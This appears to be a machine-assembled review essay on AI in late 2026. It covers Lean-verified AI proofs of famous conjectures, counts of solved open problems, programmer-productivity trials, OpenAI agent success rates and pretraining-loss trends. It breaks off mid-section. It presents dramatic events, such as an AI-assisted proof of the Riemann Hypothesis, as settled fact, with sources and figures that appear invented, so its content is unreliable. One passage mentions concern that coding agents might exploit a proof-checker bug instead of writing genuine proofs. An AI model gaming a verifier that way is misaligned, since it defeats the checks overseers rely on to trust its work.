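*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people almost always use a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The author's reputation and how convincing the argument sounds don't affect the result, so a proof from a language model has to pass the same test as one from a person.

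The phrase "checked in Lean" can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but it is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written even though it is false. This version could never be proved, but a different slip could make a hard theorem trivially easy to prove, and Lean would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

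Some statements are much harder to inspect than this one. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. A person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the code states the right theorem. In mid-November Xena reported no known claim that anyone had carefully checked the hardest definitions. The proof's success was the best evidence that the definitions were right, since wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false.

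Code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw both a paper and Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

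The kernel could also contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

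The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification follows four criteria from the Xena post:

| Question | How the Riemann proof met it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording |
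| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the one in Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including con-leche |

Some of these checks need powerful computers as well as access to the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

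University mathematicians had the hardware to check the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was publishing results on the day of the announcement, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden unproved assumption in the 17 million lines. The same code also proves the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

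On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted it the next day.

Checking the proof showed that the hypothesis is true, but understanding the proof is taking longer. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that tries to explain the argument to human readers in the style of ordinary number theory, but it still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove.

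### Counting the solved problems

Measuring how fast AI is changing mathematics takes a list of problems chosen by a rule that doesn't favor the ones AI has solved. A single famous proof isn't enough. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

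This method prevents an AI company from filling the list with problems its models happen to be good at. But mentions measure fame more than importance. A problem with a memorable name in a field with many papers will rank above an equally deep one in a small field. The count also gives every problem equal weight, although the Riemann hypothesis has far more consequences than most of the others. And it includes everything resolved during the wave of AI results, so it doesn't show how much of the work AI did in each case.

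djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This agrees with the 21% in OpenAI's October release, and it counts against the view that AI has succeeded mostly by knocking down false conjectures.

Other ways of drawing up a list have different weaknesses. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them two at a time and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500. But the models used for the ranking may overrate the importance of the kinds of problem that are easier for other language models.

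METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked instead at lists that mathematicians had drawn up earlier, such as David Hilbert's problems of 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Nobody could have chosen those problems with AI in mind, but the lists are so short that one or two solutions can change the rate a lot, and METR calls the measure crude. It also notes that the number of papers mathematicians post online has doubled in some areas in under a year. This is a poor substitute for counting solutions, because some of those papers have had no readers. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that "no human is going to read", in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and produced the text.

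The jump in djbinder's count is too large for these problems of definition to explain. If half of the 32 solutions turned out to be partial or mistaken, the remaining 16 in six months would still be four times the old record for a full year.

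## What happens when systems are put to work

Most of what people hope for from AI depends on people using it, whereas a proof is correct even if nobody uses it. A benchmark score can't show how well a system will do in ordinary work, because that work has unwritten requirements, and someone has to check the result and fit it in with what colleagues are doing.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues report preliminary tests of agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real tasks from public software projects. The agents often got the core function right, but they typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checked only the core function would have passed this work, but the project's maintainers would probably have sent it back.

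Randomized trials are the strongest evidence of how AI affects work, because chance decides who uses it, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Company records cover more people for longer, but those people choose whether to use AI, and the keenest users may already have been more productive. Surveys are weaker still, because they measure what people believe about their own work. Revenue is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that customers are willing to pay, and they may pay because a product helps them or because they are afraid of falling behind.

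### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and they had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude models.

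The programmers completed 246 tasks. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

To find out how the programmers spent their time, the METR team labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. The projects were also difficult for any newcomer, because they averaged over a million lines of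 code and had many conventions that the contributors had never written down.

The 95% interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result also applies to experts working on old projects with the tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial in which 96 of the company's engineers were given a complex assigned task. It found that AI made them about 21% faster, again with a wide margin of error. Years of experience with one project help less on an assigned task, which may explain part of the difference.

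The programmers' mistake about their own speed is the more lasting result. Even after weeks of experience, they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, not only about how much. Any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them is open to the same error.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but considers both results unreliable. The intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

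The main trouble was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large effect if programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

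METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers worked on other things while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for each task was a less reliable measure than before. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Some later accounts were less cautious. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) is also a little firmer than the original post, saying the data suggest "material acceleration".

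The refusals are some evidence too. People who turn down paid work they chose themselves because they would have to do half of it without AI must value the tools. But they could value them for making work easier rather than faster, and in 2025 programmers who liked the tools had misjudged how the tools affected their speed. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor description of programming in 2026, but METR had no reliable figure to replace it.

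### Breast screening in Sweden

A larger trial, of breast screening, gave a clearer answer. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, a program first gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

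Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, were diagnosed between screenings. That 12% difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

The trial did not measure whether the women lived longer, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. It is still much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the program read ordinary patients' mammograms and doctors later learned which women had cancer. The program also fitted into an existing routine in which a radiologist makes the decision. But it only reads mammograms, so the trial is evidence that AI can be useful and provides very little evidence about general ability.

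### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

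The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer's output had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not started yet, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These two estimates may be too low, because the methods count any gain that grew as everyone used AI more as part of the company-wide changes.

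The developers did not inflate this count by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Nobody measured the value of the extra code.

AI use raised output by 44% in code begun since 2022 and by 12% in older code, though the 12% could be chance. The smaller gain in older code fits the METR trial, whose projects were ten years old on average. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may have had more use for the tools.

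Other people then had to review the extra changes. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company made up the difference mostly with automatic review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
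| An automatic review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but they can only undo faults they have noticed. Human review is also less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of public code from 224 organizations with AI projects, found that humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. For the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% before agents came into use to below 30%.

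The company's bills show why an AI vendor's revenue is weak evidence of how much its customers benefit. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per developer rose 1.7-fold. The company had no limits on AI use and wanted the plan to succeed, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what most companies would see.

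### More code than finished software

Accepted changes are only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

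| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to release, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two can't replace each other at all and rises as they become interchangeable. The estimate here is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made for illustration, the output of one stage is

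output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what arrives from the stage before and *H* is human effort. When both are 1, the output is 1. If AI doubles *A* and people do no more than before, the output rises to 1.21. If AI multiplies *A* by ten, the output is 1.26, and it can never go higher until *H* rises as well. Several stages of this kind in a row can turn a flood of code into a modest number of releases.

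The pattern continued after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps had not, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of programmers' work.

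Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He says that this is his own opinion and that colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The GitHub figures are a reason to doubt that, since lines of code there grew far faster than anything people built with them.

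### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents over the preceding six months. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

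New figures followed on November 18. In October, agents finished without help 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied greatly by type of task. Agents completed on their own 79% of the tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

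These rates are OpenAI's estimates, and the company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Success rates would rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents. If they chose more ambitious tasks instead, the rates would understate the improvement. The records are still valuable because they cover tasks that people actually wanted done.

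News coverage focused on money. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes AI researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day" on agents. According to EconoTimes, that is what the use would cost at OpenAI's list prices, not what the company spends. The figure is also for a researcher at the 90th percentile, so one in ten used more, while the median was $2,400.

When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents. Records of finished work also suggest that agents are useful, and are less likely to be skewed by enthusiasm. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced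 work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those time estimates are approximate because language models made them.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

A 46% success rate on jobs of a few hours looks low beside METR's time horizons. Naam argues from this difference that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He converts models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and compares them with the companies' own records. For September 2026, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model, compared with about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. The best model's horizon is therefore 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. When he compares each company's records with its own model, the ratios are the 33 and 41 mentioned earlier.

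The table gives a rough check, based on fitting OpenAI's percentages for the two bands of task length with the kind of curve METR uses. Each task is treated as if it had the middle length of its band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours finished unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours finished unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
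| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points always fit such a curve exactly, so the fit doesn't show that the curve is right, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Even so, the October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. In the table, the length of task that agents finished half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the length they finished reliably hardly changed. This difference may explain why people looking at the same records disagree.

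Naam records three replies to his argument. One is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. That is a fair objection to the 26.7-hour figure, because converting the index's arbitrary units into hours adds an error of unknown size. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose records he used. That could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which involves the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI with itself.

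The third reply, that some of the tasks are impossible, is stronger than it may seem. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers set are impossible, perhaps because the researchers left out a necessary file or misunderstood the problem. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks. On METR's curve for GPT-5, that requirement makes the horizon about 5.5 times shorter. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

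The two sets of hours may also measure different things. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same problems. If OpenAI's time estimates are for people who know its code, a job that METR would count as six hours might count as one hour for OpenAI. That sixfold difference, multiplied by the 5.5-fold effect of impossible tasks, would account for the whole 33-fold gap.

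These illustrations show that METR's horizons and OpenAI's records can both be accurate, though the real sizes of the effects are unknown. Naam is right about the practical question. A manager who reads "26.7 hours at 80%" and leaves a system to do a three-day job unsupervised will usually be disappointed, whatever explains the gap.

### Where the 95% came from

The most widely repeated evidence that AI fails at work is an August 2025 claim that 95% of company AI pilots gave no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

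The figure concerns tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task. According to the report, 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had got as far as a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The headline number is everybody outside that 5%:

| What the organizations did | Share of all organizations |
|---|---|
| Never looked into such a tool | 40% |
| Looked into one but ran no pilot | 40% |
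| Ran a pilot that did not lead to successful use | 15% |
| Reached successful use | 5% |

Most of the 95% therefore never ran a pilot. Among the organizations that did, 5 in 20 succeeded, a failure rate of 75% by the report's own figures.

Success also required users or executives to describe a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that saved some time but never measured it would count as a failure, so "no measured return" doesn't necessarily mean there was no return. The 95% figure excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of the organizations had deployed. Employees at over 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI accounts for work.

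Even 75% is a rough figure, because it comes from a small group of people describing their own companies. According to the report, its numbers are based on interviews rather than official company records. Many pilots probably did disappoint, but the headline doesn't show that AI is useless at work, and it describes the tools of early 2025.

### Why the economic effect comes late

A system that can do a job may still save no time, because someone has to explain the job and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, as in OpenAI's October records. When the agent fails, the person does the work from scratch.

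expected time = time to explain and check + 0.54 × 3 hours

If explaining and checking take half an hour, the total is about 2 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 29%. If they take an hour and a half, the total is 3 hours 7 minutes, and the person would have finished sooner without the agent. This is one way a capable tool can slow experts down, as it did in METR's first trial. The time spent checking also helps explain why AI has changed mathematics faster than it has changed most offices, since a program can check a proof in Lean with very little human effort, but no such program exists for a marketing plan.

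Once checking takes little effort, other constraints slow the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, along with computing power. The weak-link formula implies the same, since improving the part of a job that AI already does well adds very little if the remaining parts still take as long as before.

Many people have also barely started using agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Although 81% had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Even the newest field studies also describe older tools than the newest benchmarks do. The data from He's company, for example, end in April 2026, before the strongest current models existed.

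The slowest step is reorganization. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, contrasts two companies. The payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI to cut customer service costs, then announced in 2025 that it would hire people again because it had gone too far. IKEA used an AI assistant to answer routine questions and retrained about 8,500 call center workers, many of them as interior design advisers. Stringham sells advice on adopting AI, and two cases prove little, but they illustrate the choice between putting AI into an existing job and changing the job. The choice also matters to investors. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey that he cites, fund managers who said companies were investing too much in AI outnumbered those who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. Those managers could be right about the spending even if the technology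 works, because companies may have to pay for it before they see returns.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes a similar pattern in factories that adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand close to the shafts. Many owners saved some fuel by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, but they left the rest of the factory unchanged.

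The big gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This usually meant building a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still ran. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated only in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's first power stations. Computers followed a similar course. Research has found that the large investments in them from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganized their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

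The precedent shows that a small economic effect in the early years is only weak evidence against a technology. It isn't evidence for the technology either, because an invention that never has a large effect looks much the same at that stage. Larger gains wherever people have organized their work around AI would be evidence in its favor, but so far there are only hints of this. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI helped much more with code begun since 2022 than with older code. That resembles the difference between new factories and old ones, but the newer code also used more modern programming tools, and the records aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

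## Whether progress is slowing now

AI could be improving quickly even if most offices have barely changed, so a claim that it is levelling off needs evidence about the systems themselves. People usually cite the fact that each improvement costs far more than the last, but that was just as true when progress was fastest, and researchers have a formula for the rising cost.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

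For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting unseen text. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

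A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Loss above *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 0.89 |
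| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the loss above *E*, so it reduces the loss by half as much as the one before. A developer who spent the same amount on every model, with the same chips and methods, would get no improvement. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years.

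Shrinking gains per dollar are therefore expected, and they don't show that scaling has hit a limit. Better evidence would be a series of large models whose loss stayed well above the scaling curve.

A small fall in loss can still make a model much more capable. On a 100-step task that one mistake would ruin, increasing a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of success from 37% to 61%. The formula predicts only the loss, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

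### The wall of 2024 and the launch of GPT-5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. One common explanation was that companies were running out of good new training text.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that December in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that scaling was continuing in another way, because models like OpenAI's o3 got better when they used more computing power while answering.

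OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. That May, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest pretraining runs Redwood knew of. Neither seemed much better than models trained with far less computing power. Good text may have been scarce, or adding more of it may have stopped helping much. GPT-4.5's reinforcement learning was also probably not very effective, which made the gains from its pretraining look smaller than they were.

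GPT-5 followed on August 7, 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", and many users disagreed. Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Some of the anger was about OpenAI withdrawing older models that people liked, rather than about GPT-5's ability. OpenAI brought one of those models back within days.

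GPT-5's 50% time horizon was on trend, even though the model disappointed many people. It was about 1.5 times as long as that of o3, released just under four months earlier. At that rate, the horizon would double in about six and a half months, close to the long-run trend of seven. People who had last used GPT-4 in 2023 would have noticed a bigger change than people who had been using o3 since April. In the fifteen months after GPT-5's launch, the longest horizon grew about seventeenfold.

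Other measures had started rising faster before the reports of a wall. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began climbing about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster that October. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, fitted several curves to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Lewis's warning that new kinds of test may have steepened the index applies here too, but it is not evidence that progress slowed.

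### What the AI100 panel wrote

Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge reported on November 10, 2026. It credits scaling, which means using ever more data and computing power, with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that this approach is now "running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

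New high-quality data is scarce and computing for the largest models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The study's panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning.

Hoffmann's formula shows why a shortage of text would matter. If a developer has 2 trillion tokens and enlarges a model from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the predicted loss falls from 1.91 to 1.87. If the developer also had ten times as much text, the loss would fall to 1.80. Even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.84 on 2 trillion tokens.

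The panel called the pace of AI progress over the past five years unprecedented and wrote that if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising, though Constantin's headline could easily give the impression that the panel thinks AI is slowing down. The panel's complaint that AI "is not yet paying its way" is about investment and returns. A field can keep advancing by other means when one way of improving runs short, as AI did when reasoning models arrived.

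### OpenAI's record of its own errors

Twelve days after the panel reported, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use this number to compare models and to set shared safety standards.

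overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, and *e* to the power of minus the loss is the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the token that actually came next.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
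| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further large changes | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are lower than those in Hoffmann's table because the text and tokens are different, so the two sets can't be compared.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in computing power should make the loss fall more and more slowly, so this acceleration is the opposite of what a plateau would look like.

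Critics who said in 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were describing something real. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But any critics who concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving were wrong. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

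The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the line is steep because a backlog of research was released together. Spreading the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 evenly over the years between gives roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice METR's slow rate and less than a third of its fast one. The next few models should help to settle the matter, because a backlog would not produce a steep fall that continues from model to model.

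The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. If the new one cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the average error per token rises by about 5% even when the model predicts the code equally well, so GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the slow period would look slower than it was and the later acceleration larger. A single tokenizer change would not explain the fall since February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

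Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the data as confirming what he had argued for a year, but would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens later in training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). A flat loss curve would therefore not prove that progress had stopped.

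### Inside Anthropic

METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

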